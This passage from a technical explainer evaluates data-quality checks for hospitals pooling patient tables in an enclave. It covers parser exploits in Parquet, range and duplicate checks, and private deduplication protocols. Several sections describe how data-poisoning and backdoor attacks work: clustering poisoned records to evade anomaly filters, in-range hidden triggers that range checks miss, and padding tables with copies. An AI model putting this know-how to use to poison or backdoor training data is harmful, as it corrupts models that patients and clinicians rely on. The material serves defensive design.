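PCORnet also had people reading the summaries, which a fully automatic check lacks. The centre's analysts raised 573 points with members, and only 15 per cent concerned format and schema. Many of the others concerned how members had extracted and converted their data, or whether the values were plausible. Qualls and colleagues give the example of an average height of five feet among children, where each height could still be a valid number in the right column. The analysts did not need to see patients' rows to notice this, so hospitals could keep some of the benefit of human review by letting the enclave release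 a few averages.

A strict limit on missing entries can reject most databases. In 44 of the 64 databases, more than 15 per cent of records lacked the patient's race, and the number was still 44 at the end. Hospitals had often not recorded race in earlier years, and nobody could fill it in afterwards. PCORnet therefore made some checks compulsory and others "investigative", meaning that a member may fail them but has to explain why. *Assessing and improving research readiness in PCORnet®* (Marsolo, Qualls and colleagues, 2025) reports that by late 2024 the network had 46 checks, which its program applied in 1,551 places. A consortium of hospitals could copy this division by refusing any table with an unknown outcome label but only asking for an explanation when patients' weights are missing.

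Marsolo and colleagues also report that 54 per cent of the databases they followed failed a check on the units of laboratory results in 2019, compared with about 6 per cent five years later. A schema check can catch a wrong unit, such as Hospital C's pounds, only if the table includes the unit. The hospitals could add a unit column that permits only "kg". The table would then fail if Hospital C's database recorded "lb" in that column, but it would pass if a clerk entered "kg" because the form required it, even with every weight still in pounds.

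Another network, OHDSI, publishes the Data Quality Dashboard, a program that runs thousands of checks on health records in a shared format called OMOP. *Transforming and evaluating the UK Biobank to the OMOP Common Data Model* reports 3,399 passes and only 18 failures for a large British research database. Nine of the failures were schema errors that people made when matching old codes to new ones by hand, such as entries in the unit column that were not units. Two more checks failed because a clinical code did not fit the patient's recorded gender, a contradiction that testing either column alone would miss. For example, 41 records of male infertility belonged to patients not listed as male.

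These figures come from the final run, after the conversion team had done its work, so they don't show how many faults the original data had. In *Migrating longitudinal African mental health data*, between 94 and 97 per cent of the schema checks passed, and the failures came mainly from tables that the researchers had left empty on purpose rather than from faults. A pass rate is also a share of checks, regardless of how many rows each one covers. *The OMOP common data model in Australian primary care data* explains that a check fails only when the share of bad rows exceeds a set limit, so a database can pass every check and still contain bad rows.

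A schema check is worth having because it keeps a training run from crashing or misreading a column, but it won't necessarily make the model's diagnoses more accurate. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which correcting only well-defined errors before training did not necessarily improve accuracy.

### Files that attack the parser

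Before any check can run, a program has to open the contributor's file. If that program has a flaw, a contributor can build a file that exploits it to get into the enclave.

This is a realistic worry for Parquet, a common file format for large tables. In *CVE-2025-30065*, Wu (2025) announced a flaw in the Java software that reads these files. A Parquet file can contain a description of its own columns, and one module handled this description so unsafely that a malicious file could run any code on the machine reading it. The flaw was in schema parsing, which a schema check has to do first. The official record, MITRE's *Apache Parquet Java* (2025), gives it the maximum severity of 10, assuming that the system accepts files from the internet and runs with high privileges. Hospitals that know each other are safer, unless an intruder has taken over one of their computers.

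The first repair, version 1.15.1, was incomplete. According to Apache, which maintains the software, that version's default settings still trusted some packages of code that an attacker could use, although only programs that read files in certain ways were at risk. Version 1.15.2 fixed the problem. The hospitals have to approve the checking program again after each such update, which gives them a reason to delay updates, but delaying this one would be a mistake.

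In September 2026 Apache described a different flaw, in the part of Parquet that handles encrypted files. A file can contain the address of the key service that holds its key. If the reading program accepts that address without checking it, the program may send its key-service access token to an attacker's server. Apache recommends that the program set the address itself. An enclave that can't open connections to arbitrary servers would also block the attack.

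The data a malicious file can reach depends on where the enclave opens it. If one enclave holds the decrypted tables of all four hospitals when it opens a malicious file from Hospital C, the attacker's code can read the other hospitals' patient records, change them, or write a passing result for a table that failed. Attestation may not reveal this, because the code arrived in a data file after start-up.

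The hospitals can limit the damage by parsing each table in a separate enclave that receives only that hospital's key and has no network connection except to pass on its output. This enclave writes the table in a very simple form, such as a plain list of numbers with a fixed count per row. A second enclave reads the list, runs the checks and signs the result. If an attacker uses Hospital C's file to take over the first enclave, the attacker can alter Hospital C's table, but Hospital C could have done that before sending it. The second enclave never opens the original file, though it must still treat the list as untrusted. A program that reads only numbers can be short enough for the hospitals' experts to check line by line.

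Limits on memory and running time are also sensible, because a malicious file may be designed only to crash the parser. Apache lists one such flaw from 2021. For a four-column table, the hospitals could agree to use plain text instead of Parquet.

### A well-formed table with the wrong outcomes

Suppose someone at Hospital C opens the finished table in a spreadsheet and sorts the outcome column without sorting the others. The zeros move to the top and the ones to the bottom, while the ages, weights and blood markers stay where they were. The table still passes all six tests: the file parses, the columns are right, the types are right, the patient codes are unique, there are no blanks, and every label is 0 or 1. The model then learns from outcomes listed beside the wrong patients.

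## What do value-range checks catch, and how far do they limit the damage?

A value-range check keeps every number in a column between an agreed lower limit, a, and an agreed upper limit, b, which limits how far a single bad record can move an average. It would not detect that someone at Hospital C had sorted the outcome column either, because 0 and 1 are valid labels in any order.

### Setting the limits

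Suppose the hospitals allow weights from 30 to 250 kg. These are hard bounds, so a value outside them fails regardless of the rest of the table. Real records contain such values. *A data quality assessment to inform hypertension surveillance*, which covers primary care in Alberta, reports women's weights from 1.8 to 477 kg. Some staff may have typed 10 instead of 100, or entered a height in metres as the weight. The hospitals' limits would catch both mistakes.

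Researchers usually set hard bounds wide, so honestly collected data rarely fail. *The Patient Outcomes Research To Advance Learning (PORTAL) Network* describes an American study that accepted weights from 50 to 1,000 pounds and heights from four to eight feet. The study excluded only 0.11 per cent of 6.26 million people for having no plausible values. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* reports that 99.98 per cent of HbA1c values, a blood marker, from diabetes patients in Florida lay between 2.5 and 25 per cent. High pass rates are weak evidence of accuracy, because most typing errors pass too. For example, a weight of 75 mistyped as 57 is still within the limits.

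Narrower limits catch more mistakes but also reject correct rows from real patients. A hospital with an obesity clinic, for example, may treat someone who weighs 260 kg. The hospitals therefore have to agree on what happens to a row that fails. If the program deletes it, the model never learns from the heaviest patients. As with format errors, it seems better to let the hospital's own staff look at the row.

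Fixed limits are the most widely used check on such numbers, according to *A statistical quality assessment method for longitudinal observations*, but a method that compares each measurement with the patient's own history did better on the heights and weights of American veterans. Because the hospitals' table has one row per patient and no history, each hospital would have to run that method on its own database before exporting the table.

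### Rules across columns

Some values are wrong only in combination. A common rule is that a patient's hospital discharge date may not come before the admission date, even if each date is valid on its own. Another rule uses the body mass index (BMI), weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres.

*Quality of Hospital Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data* applied such rules to the records of heart-failure patients. Sixteen patients had a BMI below 10 and 180 had one above 70, a total of 196 probable errors, or 0.13 per cent of visit records. In some, the weight in kilograms was greater than the height in centimetres, probably because someone had swapped the two.

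Contradictions over time were far more common. In 6.33 per cent of visit records, the patient was recorded as having no history of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, although an earlier record contained the diagnosis. For high blood pressure, the figure was 12.11 per cent. Contradictions over time also outnumbered out-of-range values in the Florida data, but by a smaller margin. About 1.3 per cent of visit dates fell before the patient's birth or after their death, while 0.09 per cent of BMI values were outside the limits of 12 and 70.

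A program can apply these rules only if the table has the columns they need. The hospitals' table has no dates or heights, which makes it simpler and less revealing about patients but gives the program less to compare. Adding a height column would help a little, although the review *Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments* cites higher error rates for height than for weight.

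### Infinite and undefined numbers

A column of decimal numbers can also contain infinity and NaN, short for "not a number". Dividing a weight by a height of zero usually gives infinity, and dividing zero by zero gives NaN. A single NaN turns the mean of its column into NaN, and during training it can spread through the whole model.

NaN can also pass a carelessly written range check, because any test of whether it is larger or smaller than a number is false. A check that rejects weights below 30 or above 250 therefore lets NaN through, while one that accepts only weights of at least 30 and at most 250 rejects it. The two checks give the same results for ordinary numbers, so the hospitals' invented test tables should include a NaN.

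Infinity fails any upper limit but passes if the column has only a lower one. In Google's TensorFlow data-validation library, *tfmd.proto.schema_pb2.FloatDomain* has separate settings for the minimum, the maximum, and whether to forbid NaN or infinite values. If the hospitals forbid NaN, they may also reject blank entries, which many programs store as NaN. If the rules allow 5 per cent of weights to be missing, the program has to count the blanks first and apply the range check to the rest.

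### Metres fail, pounds pass

Whether a range check catches a wrong unit depends on the size of the error and the width of the range.

| What happened | Value in the table | Limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone entered a height of 175 cm in metres | 1.75 | 100 to 230 | Fails |
| Someone entered a weight of 75 kg in pounds | 165 | 30 to 250 | Passes |
| Someone entered a weight of 120 kg in pounds | 265 | 30 to 250 | Fails |

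A unit error multiplies or divides the true value by a factor. If that factor is larger than b/a, the error moves every in-range value out of range. For height, b/a is 2.3 and the factor between metres and centimetres is 100, so no patient's height can pass in the wrong unit. For weight, b/a is about 8.3 and the factor is only 2.2, so most weights in pounds pass. To catch all of them, the hospitals would need limits such as 50 and 110 kg, which would exclude many real patients.

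If Hospital C exports the whole column in pounds, only patients who weigh more than about 113 kg fail. A table of 5,000 probably includes some of them, so a program that rejects a table for a single bad value would catch the mistake. A program that deletes bad rows would drop the heaviest patients and train on everyone else's weight in pounds. The number of failing rows is therefore useful in itself. Comparing the column's mean with the declared mean would catch the error more directly.

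Adding a height column would not guarantee that a range check catches a wrong weight. A patient who is 175 cm tall and weighs 75 kg has a BMI of 24. If the weight is entered as 165, the BMI comes out at 54, which is very high but still within the limits of 12 and 70.

Conversions like this are routine. *Tracking of obesity among 2‐ to 9‐year‐olds* describes an American database with 33 million records of children's weights and heights. About 90 per cent of the measurements were in American units, and the researchers had to convert them.

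### How far bad records can move the mean

Even when a range check misses a bad record, it limits the harm that record can do to an average. Suppose a table has n patients and m of their weights are wrong, but all the true and recorded weights lie between a and b. Each wrong weight differs from the true one by at most b − a. The total weight of all patients is then off by at most m(b − a), and dividing by n gives the largest possible error in the mean:

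|recorded mean − true mean| ≤ m(b − a)/n

With 100 wrong weights among 10,000 and limits of 30 and 250 kg, the bound is 100 × 220/10,000 = 2.2 kg. The same bound holds if the m bad records are invented patients added to the table. The error is usually smaller, because to reach the bound every affected patient would have to weigh 30 kg and be recorded as 250 kg. If the 100 patients weigh 75 kg and are recorded as 165 kg, the mean rises by 0.9 kg.

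Without range limits, a single record can ruin an average. One patient listed at a million kilograms raises the mean weight of 10,000 patients by about 100 kg.

The bound is useful only when m is small compared with n. If Hospital C supplies a quarter of all patients and all of its weights are wrong, the bound is 55 kg. For Hospital C's own table, the bound is 220 kg, which rules out nothing.

### A small shift in the mean can hide a large change in the model

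A model learns how columns relate to each other, which the mean of a single column doesn't measure. If someone swaps the weights of sick and healthy patients, the mean weight stays the same, but the model may learn that being heavy protects against the disease.

Extreme values are a particular problem for models that fit a straight line. Suppose 9,900 honest patients have an average weight of 75 kg, with a standard deviation of 15 kg. A fifth of them develop the disease, and the risk rises by 5 percentage points for every 10 kg. Someone then adds 100 invented patients, 1% of the new total, who all weigh 250 kg and stay healthy. Every value is in range, and the mean weight rises by only 1.75 kg. Yet in a line fitted by least squares, the standard method, the risk now rises by about 1.5 percentage points per 10 kg, less than a third of the original effect.

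This happens because least squares in effect weights each patient by the square of the distance between their body weight and the mean. A real patient is typically 15 kg from the mean, which gives 225, while an invented one is 175 kg away, which gives 30,625. Each invented patient therefore has about as much influence as 136 typical real ones. Models built from decision trees are less sensitive to these extreme values because they only use whether a body weight is above or below some threshold.

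### The permitted region

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) examines how much harm an attacker can do despite a filter. It treats the filter as a region, called the feasible set, that contains every record the filter lets through. The attacker knows the region and may add any records inside it, and the training program uses everything that remains after filtering. Trying out particular attacks would be less conclusive, because somebody might later think of a better one.

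For the hospitals' range check, the region is a box containing every combination of permitted age, weight and blood marker with a label of 0 or 1. The 100 invented patients above lie on one face of this box.

Steinhardt and colleagues derived a limit on the damage. They measured a model's errors by its loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse, and wrote ε for the number of poisoned records per honest record. Whatever records the attacker picks from the region, the trained model's average loss on honest data is, approximately, no more than

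U(θ) = average loss of θ on the honest records + ε × largest loss of θ on any permitted record

This limit holds for any model θ, so one can search for the θ that gives the lowest limit. It holds because the trained model has the lowest total loss on all the records used in training. That total can't be higher than θ's total on the same records, and the poisoned records can add at most ε times the worst permitted loss to θ's total. A smaller permitted region lowers that worst loss, which is the formal reason for having a range check.

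The procedure for finding a low limit on the damage also produces an attack. It repeatedly finds the permitted record that the current model gets most wrong and adjusts the model to fit that record better. The records it finds make up the attack. If the damage from this attack is close to the limit, no other attack can do much more.

The guarantee requires a convex loss, which many simple models have but neural networks do not. It also requires enough data for the loss on the training records to resemble the loss on new ones, and a filter that does not remove clean records that matter. Because the method needs clean data, Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for judging a filter at the design stage.

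They tested it on support vector machines, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. Their filters were stricter than a box and removed any record too far from the average record of its class. One version used the true averages, which nobody would know in practice. Another computed them from data that already contained the attacker's records.

| Data | Averages the filter used | Poisoned records per 100 honest ones | Error rate under attack |
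|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | True | 30 | At most 4% |
| Pictures of dogs and fish | True | 30 | At most 4% |
| IMDB reviews, positive or negative | True | 3 | 23%, up from 12% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | Computed from poisoned data | 30 | 40% |
| Pictures of dogs and fish | Computed from poisoned data | 30 | 22% |

So the same kind of filter can work well on one dataset and badly on another. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the result for reviews to the number of columns. There is one for each of 89,527 words, and most are irrelevant to the verdict, which gives an attacker a lot of room inside the region the filter accepts. The hospitals have only three columns besides the label, which should help them, but their box is much looser than these filters.

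The last two rows of the table matter more for the hospitals because they give a reason to fix the limits in advance from medical knowledge. Suppose the program instead accepted any weight within three standard deviations of the mean. The upper limit would be 120 kg for the honest patients above, but adding the 100 invented patients would raise it to about 145 kg. The program would still remove those 100, but it would now accept other invented patients who weigh 140 kg.

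### Filters that look for unusual records

Attackers can also evade more sophisticated filters that look for records unlike the others. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters, including one that removes records far from their nearest neighbours. The filters stopped all the existing attacks they tried, but not three new attacks they designed to get past them. Poisoned records equal to 3 per cent of the honest data raised the error rate of a spam detector from 3 to 24 per cent, and that of a model for IMDB reviews from 12 to 29 per cent.

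Part of the method was to put many poisoned records close together, so that each had near neighbours and none looked unusual. Koh and colleagues conclude that such filters suit errors that arise independently, like typing mistakes, rather than records that one person has coordinated. They also note that a poisoned record can pass every automatic filter and still look odd to a human expert. Records in an enclave don't get that expert review.

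Both papers assume an attacker who can see the honest training data. Sealing makes this harder, since Hospital C cannot read the other hospitals' tables. But Steinhardt and colleagues consider it poor practice to rely on secrecy for security, and Hospital C can estimate what the other hospitals' patients are like fairly well from its own. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) continues the research on defences with proven limits.

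### Hidden triggers made of ordinary values

The attacks described so far make a model worse for everyone, which the hospitals might notice when they test it. A backdoor, which is set off by a pattern called a trigger, is harder to notice. *CatBack* (2025), a paper on backdoors in tabular data, counts a backdoor as successful only if the model's accuracy on clean data stays nearly unchanged.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) compared triggers that use values outside a column's normal range with triggers that use only normal values. The out-of-range triggers worked, but anyone who can inspect the data could easily spot them. A range check would catch them too, provided the agreed limits are no wider than the range of the real data. With wider limits, a trigger weight of 240 kg could pass even though it is far outside what most hospitals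 see.

The in-range trigger set three columns to values that were each common but never appeared together in a clean record. In most tests, poisoning up to 3 per cent of the training data was enough for the trigger to work nearly every time. This held for several neural networks and, in further tests, for XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees. The weakest result was an average success rate of 90 per cent, for one network on a small astronomical dataset.

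A range check cannot detect such a trigger, because it tests one value at a time and every value is ordinary. Rules across columns don't help much either, because they reject impossible combinations, such as a discharge before an admission, and a trigger only has to be rare. A healthy 34-year-old who weighs 96 kg and has a slightly raised blood marker could exist, and the hospitals would want the model to learn from her if she did. Three per cent of a pool of 20,000 patients is 600 rows, which one hospital could easily supply.

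The best defence Pleiter and colleagues found examines the numbers a network computes internally for each training record, which are often distinctive for poisoned records. This needs a trained model, so it can't serve as a low-compute check before training. An attacker who knew about the defence could also evade it in most cases.

### Proving a range without an enclave

Contributors can also use mathematics alone to prove that a secret number is in range. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a system in which a few servers, run by different organisations, compute totals and averages over data that none of them can read.

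Each contributor splits its number into shares, one per server. With two servers and arithmetic modulo the prime 1,009, a hospital could split a weight of 75 kg into 612 and 472. These add up to 1,084, and subtracting 1,009 leaves 75. Each share alone is a random number and reveals nothing. Every server adds up the shares it receives from all contributors and publishes only its total. These totals together give the sum of all the weights.

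Because the values are secret, a contributor could submit a weight of a million kilograms and no server would see it. Prio therefore requires the contributor to prove that the number is in range, using its binary form. If a number is the sum of eight binary digits multiplied by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, it must lie between 0 and 255. The contributor then only has to prove that each digit d is 0 or 1, which is true exactly when d × (d − 1) = 0.

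*Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), the current draft specification for this kind of system, allows any upper limit by changing the last multiplier. For weights from 30 to 250 kg, the hospitals could subtract 30 from each weight and prove that the result is between 0 and 220. The multipliers are then 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 93, which add up to 220. A weight of 75 kg becomes 45, or 32 + 8 + 4 + 1. A weight of 265 kg becomes 235, which no choice of digits can produce because it is more than 220.

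The servers must check the digits without seeing them. In Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's design, the contributor does the multiplications itself and encodes their inputs and results in three polynomials, f, g and h, with h = f × g. It sends these to the servers in shares. The servers then test whether the equation holds at a random point that the contributor couldn't predict. If any multiplication is wrong, the equation fails at almost every point. With M multiplications and arithmetic on F possible values, a false proof passes with probability at most (2M + 1)/F, which is negligible for eight digits and F around 2¹²⁸.

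This is fast enough to use. With five servers around the world, Prio processed submissions 5.7 times more slowly than a system with no privacy, compared with 267 times for an older kind of proof. Prio can also fit linear models, because these need only sums of products of the columns, and Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh measured the overhead of encoding a heart-disease dataset's columns for this purpose. But Prio offers no general way to train neural networks, so it could replace an enclave only for simple models.

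The hospitals would also have to trust the servers instead of a chip manufacturer. The data stay secret as long as at least one server is honest, but the range check is reliable only if all of them are.

The proof establishes the same thing as a check run in an enclave. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give the example of a car that reports its speed. If the limits are 0 and 200 km/h, the servers will reject 100,000 km/h, but the car can still report any false speed up to 200. Barnes and colleagues similarly say that an attacker can add only "valid measurements" to the total. They also warn that the system does not by itself stop an attacker from posing as many contributors. Hospital C could therefore report a 75 kg patient's weight as 165 and prove that the value is in range. It could also prove the same of weights it made up for 1,800 patients who don't exist.

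## What do duplicate and near-duplicate checks find?

A duplicate check finds records that appear more than once in the training data, exactly or with small changes. A hospital that wants to pad its table can copy 1,800 rows more easily than it can invent 1,800 plausible patients. If it gives each copy a new patient code, the copies pass every format and range check that the originals pass.

### Exact copies

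To find exact copies, the program writes every record in one standard form, hashes it and looks for hashes that occur more than once. The standard form has to fix the number of decimal places, the order of the columns and the way to write a blank, because even 75 and 75.0 have different hashes. The program leaves the patient code out of the hash, since otherwise a copy with a new code would look like a new patient.

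Text needs similar rules. *Finding Similar Items*, a chapter of a data mining textbook, suggests replacing any run of spaces, tabs and line breaks with a single space. If the spaces were removed altogether, a sentence about a plane ready to touch down would wrongly be a partial match for one about a quarterback's touchdown.

Comparing hashes takes very little computation or memory. The program sorts them, which puts equal ones next to each other, and the hashes of 20,000 patients fit in less than a megabyte.

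In a table with few columns, however, two different patients can have the same row. Suppose there are 50 ages, 60 weights, 40 blood-marker levels and two labels, all equally common. That makes 240,000 possible rows. A table of 5,000 patients contains about 12.5 million pairs, so around 52 pairs will match by chance even if every patient is real. The true number would be higher, because patients cluster around typical values. If Hospital C copies 1,800 rows, it adds at least 1,800 matching pairs, which is hard to mistake for chance. So the hospitals should agree on how many repeats they tolerate instead of rejecting any table that has one. They could also record the weight and the blood marker to one more decimal place, which would allow 100 times as many rows and leave about one chance match for every two tables.

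Deleting every repeated row would be a mistake. If two 61-year-olds both weigh 75 kg and have the same blood marker and outcome, the model should learn from both, because removing one makes a common kind of patient look rarer than it is.

Exact matching misses a copied record if someone changes its weight by a kilogram. To catch such copies, the program can round numbers before hashing them. If it rounds weights to the nearest 5 kg, a one-kilogram change leaves the rounded weight the same four times out of five, so the program would still find about 1,440 of 1,800 altered copies. Chance matches would rise from 52 pairs to about 260.

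### Near-duplicates in text

Rounding doesn't work for text. Suppose the hospitals also contribute each patient's discharge letter, and someone at Hospital C copies letters and changes the names and dates. The standard way to find such copies is MinHash, which Leskovec (2025) explains in detail in *CS246*, a Stanford course on mining large datasets.

The program first cuts each letter into short overlapping pieces, called shingles. With pieces of two characters, "abcab" gives ab, bc and ca, since repeated pieces count once. In practice, pieces of eight to ten characters are common. Changing a word affects only the pieces that overlap it, so a lightly edited copy keeps most of the original's pieces. Very short pieces would be useless. *Finding Similar Items* points out that with single characters, almost all web pages would look alike.

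The Jaccard similarity, s, of two letters is the number of pieces that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in at least one. If two letters share three pieces and contain eight distinct pieces in total, s is 3/8.

MinHash estimates s from a short list of numbers instead of the full sets of pieces. A hash function gives every piece an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each letter. Every piece in the two letters combined is equally likely to have the smallest number. If that piece occurs in both letters, the program keeps the same number for both, and otherwise it keeps different ones, so the chance that the two numbers match is s. The program repeats this with, say, 100 hash functions and estimates s as the share of them that produce a match.

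Comparing every pair of documents would still take too long. A million documents make about 500 billion pairs, which would take more than five days at a million comparisons per second. The program therefore divides each list into b bands of r numbers and compares two documents only if they agree on every number in at least one band. The chance of this follows in four steps:

- Two documents agree on all r numbers of one band with probability s^r.
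- They differ somewhere in that band with probability 1 − s^r.
- They differ in all b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
- They agree on at least one band, so that the program compares them, with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

With b = 20 and r = 5, two letters with s = 0.8 agree on a given band with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.328. They differ in all 20 bands with probability 0.672²⁰, or about 0.00035, so the program fails to compare roughly one such pair in 3,000. Using 10 bands of 10 numbers instead requires fewer comparisons but misses more copies.

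| Similarity s | Chance of comparison, 20 bands of 5 | Chance of comparison, 10 bands of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.975 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.68 |

An unnecessary comparison only wastes time, because the program can then measure the similarity properly and drop the pair if it is below the threshold. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, add a stricter test, counting two documents as duplicates only if their edit similarity, which depends on how many changes turn one text into the other, is also above 0.8. But no later test can recover a pair that the program never compared. For *Zyda* (2024), a large text collection for training language models, the developers used 9 bands of 13 numbers with a threshold of 0.8. By the formula, the program would then compare only about 40 per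 cent of pairs whose similarity is exactly 0.8, but 93 per cent of those at 0.9.

### Repeats within one contribution

Repeated rows within one hospital's table may come from a faulty export, and those copies usually keep the same patient code. If the export writes one row per visit, the sickest patients count too much in training because they visit most often.

Padded tables tend to look different, with copies that have new codes and perhaps slightly altered weights. The total may also be close to the number the hospital promised. Either pattern is a reason to send the table back and ask about it. If the hospitals earn credit or payment per patient, they should base it on distinct records, so that copies earn nothing extra.

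Repetition can also strengthen an attack. Many training methods add up the errors on all records, so 100 copies of a record count 100 times as much as one. The 100 invented patients who each weighed 250 kg and stayed healthy are an example. If their rows are identical, chance can't explain them, and deleting all but one restores the estimated rise in risk to about 4.9 percentage points per 10 kg, close to the true 5. A near-duplicate check also works against the tightly clustered records that Koh, Steinhardt and Liang used to get past other filters.

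Repeated text is also a privacy problem. Lee and colleagues found one 61-word passage 61,036 times in C4, a large collection of web pages, according to *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models (Extended Version)* (Abadi, Dasu and Sarkar, 2024). Lee and colleagues also found that a model trained on C4 copied training text word for word in more than 1 per cent of what it wrote without a prompt, and that removing duplicates reduced this copying by up to a factor of ten. Larger models memorise repeated text more readily, according to the studies cited in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). A trained model is therefore more likely to reproduce a discharge letter that appears 50 times in its training data than one that appears once.

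### Repeats across contributors

A row that appears in two hospitals' tables may belong to a patient whom both treated, which is innocent and probably common in a large city. Often the two rows won't match, because the patient's weight and blood marker changed between visits. If they do match, the patient counts twice, which does little harm in training. It matters more if one copy is in the training data and the other is in the hospitals' test data. *SEDD* (2025), a paper on removing duplicates quickly with graphics processors, warns that near-duplicates in both sets inflate a model's test results. The program should therefore also compare the training tables with the test data.

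A much larger overlap suggests that someone submitted one dataset under two names, perhaps to collect credit twice. Under the same assumptions as before, two honest hospitals with 5,000 patients each would have about 104 matching pairs by chance. If nearly all 5,000 rows match, the two tables are almost certainly the same. Comparing hashes of whole files would catch this only if the files were identical, while comparing rows also catches a reordered table. Abadi and colleagues point out that an earlier system misses two files with the same records in a different order.

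### Pooled tables

When the hospitals already pool their data in an enclave, checking for duplicates across hospitals is hardly more difficult than checking one table. The program hashes the rows of all four tables, records which hospital each row came from and sorts the hashes together. It can release just the number of matches between each pair of hospitals.

Abadi and colleagues argue against pooling readable data in an enclave to find duplicates. They say this defeats the purpose of federated learning, that researchers have repeatedly broken into enclaves, and that enclaves lack the capacity for many large datasets. The first two objections matter less to hospitals that have already decided to train in an enclave, since the check exposes their data to no new risk. Capacity isn't a problem for a four-column table.

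If the data stay on each hospital's premises, the hospitals need a protocol that uses secret keys to compare rows. Exchanging plain hashes would expose the data, because a recipient could hash all 240,000 possible rows and look for matches, just as someone could guess the contents of a short manifest from its hash.

### EP-MPD

Abadi and colleagues' system, EP-MPD, relies on private set intersection, in which two parties learn which records they have in common and nothing about each other's remaining records. With four hospitals, a protocol that finds the records common to all four would miss a patient who appears in only two tables. Running a separate protocol for every pair would catch that patient, but 256 participants would need 32,640 runs.

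EP-MPD needs only 255 comparisons because it arranges them as a tree. With four hospitals, A and B first compare their rows and delete one copy of each row they share, while C and D do the same. Then A and B together compare their remaining rows with those of C and D and again delete one copy of each match, which leaves a single copy of every row.

In the faster of two versions, each pair of hospitals that needs to compare rows agrees on a secret key. They encrypt their rows with it and send only the encrypted rows to an enclave. Equal rows encrypted with the same key give the same result, so the enclave can find the matches and return them to their owners without being able to read them. This reveals to the enclave only how many rows each pair shares, and the slower version hides that number too. With 50 participants, 524,288 records each and 30 per cent duplicates, the faster version took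 1,160 seconds, the slower one took 7,653, and running a protocol for every pair took 15,974.

Removing a shared record can reveal that another party holds it, and in EP-MPD the participant even learns which one.

Abadi and colleagues tested the benefit of removing duplicates on two versions of the language model GPT-2, with ten participants and seven collections of text. They copied 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the training texts and compared training with and without the copies. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. The largest improvement was 19.62 per cent, from 34.89 to 28.04, on Shakespeare's plays with 20 per cent duplicates. With 10 per cent duplicates, the improvement on the plays was only 0.3 per cent, and in one test on the sonnets, removing the duplicates made perplexity slightly worse. Most improvements on the larger collections were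 modest, such as 1 to 4 per cent on a collection of haiku with the smaller model.

Training time fell more consistently, by up to 27.95 per cent on the sonnets with 30 per cent duplicates. Most of the saving comes from having less data to train on. Removing 30 added copies from every 130 texts makes the training data 23 per cent smaller, and the typical saving was about 22 per cent.

### FedRW

*FedRW* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2025) keeps repeated records but gives each copy less weight. Each pair of participants runs a private set intersection, without an enclave or other third party, and they tell each other how often each shared record occurs. After all the pairs finish, each participant knows the total count c for every record it holds. During training, a record's weight is roughly 1/ln(c + 1). Pairs with no participant in common can run at the same time, so eight participants need seven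 rounds for their 28 pairs.

Ye and colleagues report that FedRW was up to 28.78 times faster than EP-MPD with 50 participants. They took EP-MPD's times from Abadi and colleagues' paper, so the figure partly reflects different computers and programming. FedRW was slower than EP-MPD on small datasets.

Perplexity on the haiku fell from 2.89 with EP-MPD to 2.56 with FedRW, an improvement of 11.42 per cent, and some other collections improved more. With DistilGPT2, a smaller model, deleting duplicates from Shakespeare's plays raised perplexity from 15.07 to 16.09, while FedRW lowered it to 14.50. Abadi and colleagues found their largest benefit from deletion on this same kind of text, so it is hard to predict how much deletion will help a particular model.

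One of Ye and colleagues' arguments against deletion is that it shrank the plays from 542 texts to 417 and a poetry collection from 526 to 405. This argument is weaker than it looks, because deletion seems to have removed only the copies that the researchers had added. Adding 30 per cent to 417 gives 542, and adding 30 per cent to 405 gives 526.

Lower weights also give less protection against deliberate repetition. Under FedRW's formula, two copies of a record together count about 1.3 times as much as one, which is reasonable for a patient treated at two hospitals. But 100 copies count about 15 times as much, so an attacker still gains by copying.

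### Deduplication-while-Training

EP-MPD and FedRW both finish looking for duplicates before training starts. If one participant loses its connection, the others may have to start again, and a hospital that joins late has to compare its data with everyone else's. *Deduplication-while-Training* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looks for duplicates during training instead.

A key server helps each participant compute a tag for every record. The participant disguises the record's hash with a random number, the server applies its secret key, and the participant removes the disguise. The server never sees the hash, but identical records get the same tag. A second server, which must not share information with the first, keeps a table of tags. The first participant to claim a tag trains on that record, and any others that hold it keep their copies in reserve. If that participant disconnects, one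 of the others takes over.

Wang and colleagues compared their system with their own version of EP-MPD. Their system cut the time to recover from disconnections during training by up to 93.04 per cent. It cut the delay for late participants by up to 94.18 per cent if they joined while the others were still looking for duplicates, and by up to 78.87 per cent if they joined during training. Finding the duplicates took slightly longer than with EP-MPD, but this was a small part of the total, about 3 seconds out of 42 with ten participants.

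The test was small, with about 1,000 haiku per participant in most runs, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure perplexity. They also had participants come online up to 20 seconds apart, which favours a system that doesn't wait. Four hospitals with reliable connections would gain less from such a system.

### Participants who break the rules

All three protocols assume that participants follow the rules. In EP-MPD, each participant removes the repeats within its own data before the comparison begins, so a hospital that has padded its table can skip this step. Wang and colleagues mention participants who falsely deny having a record, but leave defences to others. A pooled check doesn't depend on Hospital C's cooperation, because the approved program runs on the table that Hospital C submitted. This is a strong reason to prefer the enclave for catching padding.

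### Loose thresholds and rewritten records

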